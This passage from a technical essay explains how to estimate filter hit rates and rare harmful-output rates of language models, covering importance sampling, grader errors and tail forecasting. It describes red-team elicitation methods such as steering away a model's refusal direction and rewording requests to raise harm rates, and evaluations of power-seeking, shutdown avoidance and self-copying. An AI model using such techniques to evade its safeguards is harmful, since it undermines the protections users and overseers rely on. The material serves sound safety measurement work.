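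The hit rate remains almost unknown. By the rule of three, up to 3/5,000 (0.06%) of the unflagged outputs could be harmful, which would mean about 6,000 misses among 9,990,000 outputs. The filter caught 2,000 harmful outputs from a total that could be anywhere from 2,000 to about 8,000, so its hit rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 100%. The base rate could be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.08%.

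More labels narrow this range slowly. To show that the hit rate is at least 50%, reviewers would have to label about 15,000 unflagged outputs and find none harmful. Showing that it is at least 90% would take about 135,000, again with none harmful. The filter's hit rate would have to be above 90% to pass this second test, since at exactly 90% reviewers would find three harmful outputs on average.

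### Drawing likely events more often

Most unflagged outputs are obviously harmless, so it seems wasteful to give each of them the same chance of being read. **Importance sampling** draws likely events more often than they occur and then corrects for the unequal chances. (The same technique can make a language model produce harmful outputs more often, but here it only decides which existing outputs to label.)

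The evaluator starts with a **proposal**, which gives each of the N cases a probability q of being the next one drawn, usually based on the classifier's own score. Each drawn case then gets a **weight**, w = 1/(Nq). A case that is ten times as likely to be drawn as it would be in a random sample counts for a tenth as much. Every case that might be an event needs a q above zero, because weighting can't correct for cases that can't be drawn.

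After labelling, the **estimator** of the hit rate is

Ĥ = (total weight of flagged events) / (total weight of all events).

In a random sample every weight is 1, and Ĥ is just the share of events flagged. With n labels, its **variance** is approximately

Var(Ĥ) ≈ [average of w × y × (f − H)² over all N cases] / (np²),

where y is 1 for events and 0 for non-events, and f is 1 for flagged cases and 0 for the rest. If every weight is 1, this reduces to H(1 − H)/(np), the square of the standard error given earlier. Small weights on the events bring the variance down, but one event with a very large weight can dominate it.

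Marchant and Rubinstein derive the sampling distribution, or proposal, that minimises the variance of the estimate for a broad family of measures. For the hit rate H, the probability of drawing a case is proportional to (1 − H)√r if the case is flagged and H√r if it is not, where r is the probability that the case is an event. With H = 0.9, an unflagged case is nine times as likely to be drawn as a flagged case with the same r, because a miss moves the estimate nine times as far as a hit.

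Nobody knows H or r in advance, so Marchant and Rubinstein label in batches. They start from the classifier's scores and update their estimates and the proposal after each batch. They tested the method on seven datasets, mainly to estimate the F1 score. The most unbalanced dataset had 3,381 non-events per event. In one dataset, a classifier had to find about 50 matching pairs of product records among 53,753. The mean squared error of random and of stratified sampling was at least ten times that of importance sampling. Because this error falls roughly in proportion to the number of labels, random sampling would have needed about ten times as many labels to match it. The advantage largely disappeared on less unbalanced data.

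In *Low-Shot Validation*, Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021) focus on budgets of fewer than 300 labels. They tested image classifiers on categories that made up at most 0.1% of the data. A classifier's scores are often poor estimates of r, so their method uses the labels from each batch to recalibrate the scores before choosing the next batch. It matched the quality of competing methods' estimates with up to ten times fewer labels. With as few as 100 labels, the standard deviation of the estimated F1 was about 0.07, compared with about 0.055 for a random set of 50,000 labelled images with about 50 images per category.

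Updating the proposal after every batch is inconvenient if a company sends all its cases to reviewers at once. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines the two methods in a single batch. It divides the cases into groups, allocates labels to each group in proportion to its size, and uses importance sampling within each group. For a handwritten-digit classifier with an error rate of 0.99%, 100 labels chosen this way were worth about 900 random ones. On a private dataset with an error rate of 0.44%, 500 labels were worth about 3,200.

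On the digits, the batch-by-batch method of Marchant and Rubinstein did slightly better than the combined method, with each label worth about ten random ones. On a small breast-cancer dataset, plain importance sampling was slightly worse than random sampling because the scores were a poor guide. The combined method was 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling there. All these figures are for the overall error rate. For a filter of very rare harm, nearly all errors are false alarms, so a precise error rate would provide little information about the hit rate.

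Large platforms also use importance sampling to estimate the base rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has run daily for over a year. A post's chance of being drawn is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score. In three policy areas, the share of violating posts in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high as when posts were drawn by views alone.

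An evaluator can also rely on the score too heavily. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, Dobi and colleagues raised the score to different powers before using it to set each post's chance of being sampled. Using the unchanged score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46% compared with ignoring the score, as much as collecting about 3.4 times as many labels would. Squaring the score narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. Raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the unchanged score, because low-scoring posts were so unlikely to be sampled that those that were had enormous weights.

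### Events that the score ranks as harmless

A guiding score saves labels only where it is roughly right, and the most important misses may be the events to which it gives a very low score. Suppose that the filter in the earlier example misses 500 harmful outputs, so that its true hit rate is 0.8, and that 450 of them score just below the flagging threshold. The evaluator keeps the same budget of 5,500 labels but moves half of the unflagged labels to the 90,000 unflagged outputs with the highest scores:

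| Group | Outputs | Harmful | Labels | Outputs each label stands for | Harmful outputs expected among the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 20 | 100 |
| Unflagged, higher scores | 90,000 | 450 | 2,500 | 36 | 12.5 |
| Unflagged, low scores | 9,900,000 | 50 | 2,500 | 3,960 | 0.013 |

About 99 times in 100, reviewers find no harmful output in the low-scoring group and estimate a hit rate of about 2,000/2,450, or 0.82, which is close to the truth. Otherwise they find one, which counts as 3,960 misses and lowers the estimate to about 0.31.

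Now suppose the score works badly on some outputs, such as those in a particular language, and the low-scoring group contains 5,000 harmful outputs instead of 50. The true hit rate is then only 0.27, but there is a 28% chance that the 2,500 outputs labelled from that group will include none of the harmful ones. In that case, the evaluator would report a hit rate of about 0.82 with a margin of about 9 points, and nothing in the sample would reveal the mistake.

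A more cautious evaluator would apply the rule of three to the low-scoring group. Finding nothing harmful in 2,500 labels is still consistent with about 12,000 harmful outputs there, so the hit rate could be as low as 14%. With all 5,000 labels spread evenly over the unflagged outputs, the lower limit was 25%. Using the score to choose which outputs to label therefore gives a better estimate if the score is good, but a weaker guarantee without that assumption.

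In each round, the method used by Poms and colleagues draws only from the highest-scoring cases, up to a limit that starts at six times the number of flagged cases and rises slowly. They acknowledge that this may undersample misses, but found that the reduction in variance far outweighed the bias. That is reasonable for photographs, where most true examples of a category score highly. In the example above, after nine rounds and about 5,100 labels, the method could still have drawn from only 300,000 of the 10 million outputs, so it could not have found most of the blind spot.

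Dobi and colleagues add a small constant to every score so that every case has some chance of selection, but this solves only part of the problem. When they made the simulated score less informative, their estimates stayed correct on average, but the intervals became up to 63% wider. An estimator that is correct on average can still be badly wrong in one sample, and an evaluator usually has only one. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro likewise warn that their method may not save labels when the proposal matches the actual errors very poorly.

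A second, unrelated guide may find events that the first one misses, if the two tend to miss different kinds. An evaluator might choose some cases by the filter's score, others by user reports or a different model's judgement, and the rest at random. But events that no guide picks out can still turn up only in the random part of the sample, at their base rate.

### Errors in the labels

So far every label has been correct. In practice, the graders who label the sample also make mistakes, and for very rare events even a tiny error rate can swamp the result. If a grader recognises a share s of the events and wrongly labels a share e of the non-events as events, the measured base rate is

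sp + e(1 − p).

Dobi and colleagues point out that when the base rate and e are both 0.1%, about half of the apparent violations are false. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a grader with the same e who recognises every harmful output produces about 100 false violation labels for each true one.

This ruins the estimate of the hit rate. Take 10 million outputs and a filter with H = 0.9 and F = 0.01, and suppose the grader's mistakes are independent of the filter's:

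| | Outputs | Flagged by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and labelled harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Benign but labelled harmful | 10,000 | 100 |
| All labelled harmful | 10,100 | 190 |

The filter's hit rate appears to be 190/10,100, or about 2%, although it is really 90%. Nearly all the apparent events are benign, so the apparent hit rate is close to the false-alarm rate.

If the mistakes are not independent, the result can be misleading in the other direction. Dobi and colleagues report that the false labels in their system are rarely on plainly innocent posts and usually on posts close to the policy's boundary. A filter is also more likely to flag such cases. If it flags 90% of the outputs that the grader mislabels, its apparent hit rate is 90%, and would still be 89% if it caught none of the truly harmful ones. The filter could flag that many mislabelled outputs if it and the grader come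 from similar models and learned the same mistakes.

A grader that overlooks harmful outputs can also make the filter's hit rate look too high. Suppose the filter catches 90 of 100 harmful outputs. The grader never labels a harmless output as harmful, and it recognises all 90 that the filter caught but only 5 of the 10 that the filter missed. The apparent hit rate is then 90/95, or about 95%, while the true rate is 90%.

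The measured base rate can be corrected if s and e are known, with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (measured base rate − e) / (s − e).

The correction works well when e is small compared with p. At a base rate of one in a hundred thousand and an e of 0.1%, the measured rate is about 0.00101, and the evaluator must subtract 0.00100 from it. A 1% error in e would change the answer by 100%. To know e to within 1%, the evaluator would need about 38 million benign outputs with known labels, which is more than the 25 million needed for the direct test.

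Checking the positive labels again is usually better. In the example, a second grader with the same e but independent mistakes would cut the 10,000 false labels to about 10. Two language models with similar training are unlikely to be that independent, so experts may have to make the last check. They could feasibly read the roughly 10,000 outputs labelled positive, but not all 10 million. Rechecking the positives will not find harmful outputs that the first grader labelled benign.

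Published figures suggest that 0.1% is optimistic for a single grader. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) used GPT-5-Nano to judge whether responses broke a safety policy. The model agreed with human labels on 92% of items in one dataset and 93% in another. Some of the disagreements may be human errors, and both datasets contain far more borderline material than ordinary traffic, so e on ordinary traffic could be much lower than 7%. But it would have to be thousands of times lower to fall below a base rate of one in a hundred thousand.

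Importance sampling magnifies the effect of some of these mistakes. In the example with three groups, an e of 0.1% would produce two or three false labels among the 2,500 low-scoring outputs, and each would count as 3,960 misses. The estimated hit rate would fall from 0.82 to about 0.16. Since so few cases have such large weights, experts can check every one. Similarly, when their measured rate jumps, Dobi and colleagues label the same posts again and send the most influential positives to experts.

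### Events made for the test

If real traffic contains too few events, an evaluator can create some. Red-teamers, people who try to provoke a system into harmful behaviour, may produce 246 harmful outputs in a few days, and a language model can write them in minutes. Medical researchers do something similar. The respiratory panel study planned to add archived and contrived specimens for the rarer infections, because its enrolment target assumed an average prevalence and did not guarantee enough patients with each infection.

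Made-up events can provide enough cases for a test, but the hit rate measured on them, like the false-alarm rate, depends on the mix of cases in the test set. Suppose a filter catches 95% of overt weapons instructions and 40% of disguised ones. If 80% of the test events are overt, the hit rate is 84%, and 246 events give a margin of about 5 points. If only 30% of the harmful outputs in real use are overt, the true hit rate is 56.5%, far outside the interval. Adding ten thousand test events with the same mix would narrow the interval around 84% without moving it closer to the true rate.

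Differences of this size do occur. Sandoval and Topcu imitated new attacks by adding harm categories that they had held out when training their own monitoring layer. Llama Guard 3 missed between 10.5% and 40.9% of unsafe items across ten categories. An average over the ten would depend on how many items the researchers included from each. Tuzhykov found a similar gap between synthetic messages written by Claude and those written by Qwen.

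The source of the labelled events can bias the measured hit rate in either direction. Red-teamers who look for outputs that get past the filter will collect unusually difficult events, so the hit rate will be too low. A language model asked for harmful examples may produce obvious ones, which would make the hit rate too high. Events from the filter's own past flags inflate it even more, because an unchanged filter will catch all of them. User reports are real events, but users may not report content they were looking for. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and the prevalence they measured.

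Separate hit rates for each kind of event are therefore more useful than a single average. An evaluator who later learns how often each kind occurs in real use can recalculate the average with the right weights. Estimating each of ten hit rates to within 5 percentage points takes up to 246 events per kind if the hit rates are 0.8 or higher, and more if they are closer to one half. Made-up events are also a good way to find blind spots, because a single disguised output that the filter reliably misses proves that one exists. Estimating how often such outputs occur in real use still requires random samples of traffic, or a statistical model that extrapolates from more common events.

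## Estimating how often a language model produces harmful outputs

Precision and the CSI depend on the base rate p, which for an output filter is the share of a model's outputs that are harmful. Since 2024, researchers have been developing ways to estimate very small probabilities of this kind with far fewer outputs than direct sampling needs.

By itself, p says nothing about the filter's hit rate H. A model that produces ten harmful outputs per million has the same p whether the filter catches all ten or none, because H depends on how the filter's scores relate to harm. An estimate of p helps with H only if reviewers also know the share of outputs that the filter flags, q, and the precision of those flags:

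H = q × precision / p.

In the previous section's example, a filter that flagged 0.1% of outputs with a precision of 20% could have had any hit rate from 25% to 100%. A separate estimate of the base rate, p = 0.00025, would put the hit rate H at 80%. But if that estimate could be ten times too low, H could be as low as 8%, which is below the 25% minimum, and the estimate would add nothing. To be useful, the estimate would also have to describe the same traffic and use the same definition of harm.

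### Rare queries and rare outputs

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and harmful instructions the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the probability that a query produces a given behaviour the query's **elicitation probability**, written r here. The base rate p is the average of r over all queries that users send.

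A base rate of one in 100,000 can therefore arise in very different ways. One query in 100,000 might produce harm every time while the others never do. An evaluator then has to try a great many queries but needs only one output from each. Alternatively, every query might have an r of 0.00001. The evaluator can then use any query but needs about 100,000 outputs to see one harmful one. In the first case, a user who discovers the bad query can get harmful outputs on demand. In the second, no user can get them reliably, but they keep occurring at a low rate across all queries.

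Harmful outputs from real models can be rare across requests and rare among repeated answers to the same request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 openly harmful requests, without any jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards). When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words at random according to their probabilities and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

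### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues use a few hundred queries to predict what will happen over tens of thousands. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw m queries from the same source as the queries expected in deployment, and measure r for each.
2. Convert each r to a score, ψ = −log(−log r), which rises with r and has no upper limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note the share S of queries that score at least as high as each. For 1,000 queries, S is 0.001 for the highest score and 0.002 for the next.
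4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, by least squares.
5. For a deployment of n queries, find the score at which the line reaches S = 1/n, which is ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back with r = exp(−e^(−ψ)).

On such a line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies log r by the same fraction. Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have an r of at least 10^(−6) and the riskiest 0.1% have an r of at least 10^(−4). Log r has gone from −6 to −4, so the fraction is two thirds, and the next two values are about −2.7 and −1.8. The riskiest query in 10,000 therefore has an r of about 0.002, and the riskiest in 100,000 has an r of about 0.017. An evaluator who tried 1,000 queries and found that the worst produced harm about once in 10,000 attempts would forecast that the worst of 100,000 queries will do so about once in 60.

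The straight line comes from extreme-value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values, suitably rescaled, follows one of three distributions. For the one called the Gumbel distribution, the share of values above ψ is

S = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)),

where μ and β set its location and spread. When ψ is large, this is close to e^(−(ψ − μ)/β), and the logarithm of that is a straight line with slope −1/β.

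Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel tail by analogy with training language models, where the logarithm of a model's error falls steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used. They see drawing more queries and keeping the worst one as another kind of optimisation. The analogy is suggestive but proves little, so the case for the method depends on how well it forecasts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

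Misuse was one of two kinds of behaviour tested. Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained to comply with any request, write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their untuned base models were to reveal dangerous information. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the information, or of a keyword in that sentence, because a single pass through the model gives this probability.

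To study misaligned actions, the researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. With each prompt, they measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to pick the bad answer to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

Jones and colleagues made three forecasts: the elicitation probability of the riskiest query, the share of queries with an elicitation probability above a threshold, and the chance that n queries, with one output each, produce at least one harmful output. Their evaluation sets held 100 to 1,000 queries. For the riskiest-query forecast, the deployment sets held 10,000 to 90,000 queries, 10 to 900 times as many. For the chance of any harmful output, they reused queries to simulate deployments of up to 500,000 queries.

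As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the evaluation set, so that ordinary queries influenced the forecast as well as risky ones. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so that an error of 1 is a factor of ten in either direction:

| Forecast | Straight-line fit | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
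| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: riskiest system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of prompts above a threshold | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The straight-line fit did better in every row, but its average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts of the riskiest misuse query were within a factor of ten. To produce that average, the other 28% must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average. Larger evaluation sets reduced the error. For deployments of 10,000 queries, it fell from 2.15 with 100 evaluation queries to 1.29 with 1,000.

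The third row matters most for the base rate, p, because the expected chance of at least one harmful output in n random queries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If that chance is 50% for 100,000 queries, p is about seven in a million. When the chance is small, it is close to np, so a forecast that is off by 1.3 orders of magnitude makes p wrong by a factor of about 20. The calculated precision of a filter for rare harm would then be wrong by about the same factor.

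In a smaller test that came closer to measuring real harm, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the keyword. The forecast's average error for the riskiest query was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the evaluation set. When the highest elicitation probability was below one half in evaluation but above it in deployment, the forecast was above one half 75% of the time.

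The straight-line fit was too low in only 34% of the main misuse forecasts, compared with 72% for the baseline. When Jones and colleagues used the forecasts to choose between two models for writing red-team queries, they found that the overestimates grew the further they extrapolated. A tail that bends downwards would have this effect. A Gumbel limit does not guarantee a straight line over several powers of ten. For example, the largest of many normally distributed values tends to a Gumbel distribution, but the logarithm of the normal tail probability curves downwards. A line through the top 1% and top 0.1% puts the top 0.001% at 4.62 standard deviations above the mean, when the true value is 4.26.

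Jones and colleagues acknowledge that using only ten scores makes the forecasts sensitive to which queries are in the evaluation set, and that the set may be too small to reach the true tail. Even under ideal conditions, ten scores determine the slope only to within about 30%. In the worked example, that uncertainty alone would widen the forecast of 0.017 to a range of about 0.005 to 0.04. The method gives no margin of error. The tests also assume that deployment queries come from the same source as evaluation queries, although attackers may adapt to the model. The longest extrapolations covered about three powers of ten, while a real deployment may involve billions of queries.

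### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Measuring r by repeated sampling requires many outputs when r is small. If r is 0.0001, a sample of 500 outputs will contain no harmful ones about 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues address this problem by using importance sampling to help generate harmful outputs. In the previous section, evaluators used the same method to choose which existing outputs to label.

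They begin by making an altered version of the model that refuses less often. Running the original on harmful and harmless prompts and subtracting the average internal activations gives a direction associated with refusal, which they then partly remove from the activations as the model writes. This is called activation steering. The altered model writes k outputs, a grader judges each one, and each output gets a weight

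w = (probability that the original writes it) / (probability that the altered model writes it).

The estimate of r is the total weight of the harmful outputs divided by k. Suppose 100 of 500 outputs from the altered model are harmful, and each of those 100 is 0.0005 times as likely under the original model as under the altered one. The estimate is then 100 × 0.0005/500, or 0.0001.

The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can write every harmful output that the original can, but that isn't enough to keep its variance low. Ideally, the altered model would write only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the original does. Every weight would then equal r, and a single output would give the exact answer. Strong steering produces more harmful outputs, but the original would hardly ever write many of them, so their weights are tiny and a few outputs with larger weights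 make up most of the total.

Longer outputs make this worse because the weight is a product of the ratios between the two models' probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word). If the original is 5% more likely than the altered model to write each of 200 tokens, the weight is about 17,000. To limit this, Angell and colleagues blend the two models' probabilities at each token and can switch to the original after the first few tokens, which makes the ratio 1 for the rest. They test different steering strengths, blends and switching points on a tenth of the requests, choose the combination that comes closest to the ideal model, and use it for all requests to that model.

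### The claim about 500 samples

The estimates from 1,000 outputs per request generally agreed with direct estimates from 10,000. Angell and colleagues also estimated rates of flattery and made-up facts in two models, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for flattery, the rarer trait. Overall, they report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities on the order of 0.0001.

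That claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak at the lower end. A request with an r of 0.0001 yields one harmful answer in 10,000 on average. If a direct test of 10,000 answers finds exactly one, the exact 95% interval runs from 0.0000025 to 0.00056, so the reference value is itself very uncertain. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers. At an r of 0.0001, this removes 37% of the requests, and the direct estimates for the rest are too high on average.

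The paper reports much smaller estimates, down to five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. An estimate that small would be too expensive to confirm by direct testing. A low estimate may also mean that the altered model never wrote the kind of harmful answer that the original model occasionally gives.

Grok-3 reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, and the wording often changed the estimated risk by several powers of ten. Angell and colleagues then ran a more useful test of the larger estimates by sampling 100 answers directly from the original models for a subset of 100 requests. The results supported those estimates. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the rewordings with the highest estimates. An evaluation that uses one wording of each request can therefore badly underestimate the risk.

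They also used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, with good results. This is much easier than the forecasts Jones and colleagues attempted, because the deployment set was only about twice as large as the evaluation set, and a random split would have put about seven rewordings of each request in the evaluation set. A more promising use of these estimates is to fit the straight line to them instead of to the probability of a fixed sentence.

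### The problem posed in 2024

Research on small language models had already produced methods that could be checked at much lower probabilities. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton defined **low-probability estimation** as the task of estimating how often a random input makes a chosen token the model's most probable next one. The model's output shows exactly whether this happened, and only the input is random. They used models with one, two or four layers and ran 2^32 inputs, about 4.3 billion, from each of eight distributions to get probabilities to check the methods against.

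Two of the methods use importance sampling over inputs, searching for inputs that produce the token and then reweighting them. A third, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each of n recorded activation vectors into a part that makes the token more likely and a remainder. It then combines every such part with every remainder to form n² artificial vectors, assuming that the two parts are independent.

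*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) revisits the problem for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The search methods often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and estimated their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had used an error measure that is infinite when an estimate is zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them. The adjustment formula was fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

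Parulekar and Liu replace that measure with one that stays finite. For a true probability v and an estimate u, the penalty is

∫ (t − v)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, taken from v to u.

The small constant ε prevents an infinite penalty when u is zero, and α sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. With α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets about the same penalty as one ten times too high. With α = 2, the penalty for the low estimate is nearly five times that for the high one.

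They also propose a new estimator based on **multilevel splitting**, which expresses a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. If a tenth of cases pass each level, six levels reach one in a million. The method starts with a population of activation vectors and scores each by how far the chosen token is ahead of or behind the most likely other token. At each level it discards the lowest scorers, copies the others and moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that falls below the level. A distribution fitted to real activations keeps the moves realistic.

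The best method depended on α. With α = 1.5, the new estimator beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. With α = 2, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. This is a reason to state how bad each kind of error is before choosing an estimator, as when choosing a flagging threshold.

The reference probabilities are least precise for the rarest tokens. If a token has a probability of one in a billion, about four of the 4.3 billion inputs are expected to produce it, so the reference probability has a standard error of about 48% of its value. Parulekar and Liu note that their sampler may reach activations that no text produces. Nobody has shown that the results hold for large models, natural prompts or harm that unfolds over a whole answer.

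### Black-box models

Activation steering and activation sampling both require access to a model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) instead applies multilevel splitting to prompts, which requires only the model's responses. Its method, RareTrap, draws 200 random numbers and converts them into a 40-token prompt using the vocabulary of a small surrogate model. Small changes to the numbers produce related prompts, so the sampler can move gradually towards worse behaviour.

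The behaviours are very long answers, of at least 20,000 tokens in most tests, and extreme repetition. Both waste computing power, but neither is harmful content. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the best tenth of 1,000 prompts produced at least 878 tokens. Two further levels, with 900 new prompts for each population, raised the bar to 1,719 and then 8,118 tokens. In the final population, 33.5% of prompts reached 20,000 tokens, which gives

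0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335.

This took 3,700 prompts. The same number of independent prompts would have produced about one such answer.

The paper's headline figure of 200 evaluations applies only when at least a tenth of the prompts produce the behaviour, which is not rare. In 16 of the 40 tests on open models, the method stopped after 200 evaluations without any splitting. The other 24 tests took between 1,900 and 3,700 prompts.

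With the same surrogate, the estimated probability of a very long answer ranged from 0.0013 for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 1 for Phi-4-reasoning. Changing the surrogate changes the prompts, which altered some estimates by nearly a factor of 100. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the estimate was 0.545 with the model as its own surrogate and 0.0093 with Qwen3-0.6B. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as comparisons under controlled conditions, not as rates to expect in deployment. They compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four settings, and its average estimates fell within the 95% intervals. They do not claim that it is accurate for events rarer than those.

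### Comparing the methods

| Study | What is rare | Access needed | Smallest probability checked | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Queries with a high chance of harm | Output probabilities, or many outputs per query | About one query in 100,000 | Ten scores misrepresent the tail, or the queries change |
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful outputs to one query | Model weights | About 0.0001, where the direct check is itself weak | The altered model seldom writes what the original would |
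| Parulekar and Liu | Inputs that produce a chosen token | Internal activations | About one in a billion, on tiny models | The fitted activations differ from real ones |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts that cause long or repetitive answers | Responses only | The range of four direct comparisons | The artificial prompts differ from real ones |

None of these studies estimates p for real traffic. The studies by Jones and colleagues and by Angell and colleagues mostly measure misuse on queries that ask for harm, so a developer would also need to know how common such queries are. If such queries make up 0.1% of traffic and 1% of the answers to them are harmful, they contribute one harmful output per 100,000 outputs. The other 99.9% of traffic would contribute about as many if its average r were 0.00001, so a developer can't ignore ordinary queries. OpenAI's deployment simulation, as Eshra and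 colleagues describe it, measures behaviour on realistic conversations, but it becomes imprecise when the behaviour is very rare.

### Errors by the harm grader

All of these estimates count the outputs that a grader or a fixed rule labels as harmful. If a grader recognises a share s of harmful outputs and mislabels a share e of harmless ones, an elicitation probability of r is measured as sr + e(1 − r), as with the base rate in the previous section. The measured value therefore cannot fall below about e, however many outputs the evaluator samples.

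In the straight-line fit, false labels distort the forecast most when they are concentrated on a few queries. Suppose 990 of 1,000 queries produce plain refusals, and the other ten produce harmless safety advice that the grader mislabels one time in five. Those ten queries provide all the scores for the fit, so the forecast reflects the grader's mistakes. Missing harmful outputs also distorts the forecast. Counting only one fixed sentence, for example, misses every other way of giving the same instructions. If that sentence accounted for only a tenth of the harmful outputs in the worked example, the exponents would be 7 and 5 instead of 6 and 4, and the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 0.017 to 0.003.

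Importance sampling makes false labels rarer, but each one distorts the estimate more. In the example with 500 outputs, the 400 harmless ones have an average weight of about 1.25, because the original model writes harmless answers more often than the altered model does. One false label among them adds 0.0025 to the estimate, which is 25 times the true risk. If e is 0.1%, there is a 33% chance of at least one false label among the 400. Comparing the estimate with direct sampling would not reveal a systematic grading mistake, because Angell and colleagues use the same grader for both.

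The finding that most requests eventually get a harmful answer from some models also depends on the grader's accuracy. If e were one in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to give at least one harmful answer to 63% of requests after 10,000 attempts. The 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B suggests that e is lower. If the grader's errors were spread evenly over the requests, e could be no higher than about one in 50,000 for that model's answers, though it might be higher for models that hedge more.

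Parulekar and Liu avoid false positives from a grader because a computer can check which token is most probable, and Eshra and colleagues avoid them by measuring length and repetition. Multilevel splitting with a harm grader would still have the problem, since the sampler moves towards whatever gets a high score. If the true probability is one in a million and the grader's false positive rate e is one in 10,000, about 99% of the prompts that reach the final level would get a high score without producing any harm.

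## Fitting a tail model to estimate the hit rate for rarer events

When events are too rare for a direct test, an evaluator can measure the hit rate H on more common, less severe events and extrapolate with the model from the third section, H ≈ κp^(1/η − 1). This requires estimates of the tail exponent η and the scale constant κ. *Verification for deterministic forecasts of rare, binary events* (Ferro, 2007) gives simple formulas for both.

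The evaluator needs n cases, each with a classifier score X and a severity measurement Y. Yes/no labels are not enough, because the method depends on how severe each event is. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Rank the cases by X and, separately, by Y, giving rank 1 to the lowest value.
2. Convert each rank to an exponential score, −log[1 − rank/(n + 1)].
3. For each case, take the smaller of its two exponential scores and call it Z.
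4. Choose a starting base rate p0, below which the model is assumed to hold, and set w0 = −log p0.
5. Count the cases with Z above w0, and call this number m.
6. Estimate η as the average of Z − w0 over those m cases. If the average is above 1, set η to 1.
7. Estimate κ as (m/n) exp(w0/η).

Suppose that one of 10,000 cases has rank 9,900 on the classifier score and 9,990 on severity. Its exponential scores are 4.60 and 6.81, and Z is the smaller of the two, 4.60. For a recalibrated classifier, the case stops being a hit at a base rate of about e^(−4.60), or 1%, because below that rate it no longer ranks high enough on the classifier score. With p0 = 0.05, w0 is 3.00, so the case contributes an excess of 1.60 to the average in step 6.

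### Why the average excess estimates η

By the Ledford and Tawn result from the third section, Z exceeds a high level z with a probability of about κe^(−z/η). The probability that it exceeds w0 + x, given that it exceeds w0, is then

κe^(−(w0 + x)/η) / κe^(−w0/η) = e^(−x/η).

The constant cancels, which leaves an exponential distribution with mean η. The maximum-likelihood estimate of that mean is the sample average, which step 6 computes. Step 7 sets κ so that the model's probability of exceeding w0, κe^(−w0/η), equals the observed share m/n.

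The average excess is about 1 if score and severity always have the same rank, and about 1/2 if they are unrelated.

De Carvalho and Ramos (2012) point out in *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II* that taking the smaller value turns a problem about two quantities into a problem about one. Evaluators can therefore use standard tools for the extremes of a single quantity. The average excess is a version of one such tool, the Hill estimator.

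### A worked example

Suppose that n = 10,000, p0 = 0.05, m = 200 and the average excess is 0.8. Then η = 0.8 and

κ = 0.02 × exp(3.00/0.8) ≈ 0.85.

The hit rate is easier to interpret if the formula for κ is put back into the model:

H = [m/(np0)] × (p/p0)^(1/η − 1) = 0.40 × (p/0.05)^0.25.

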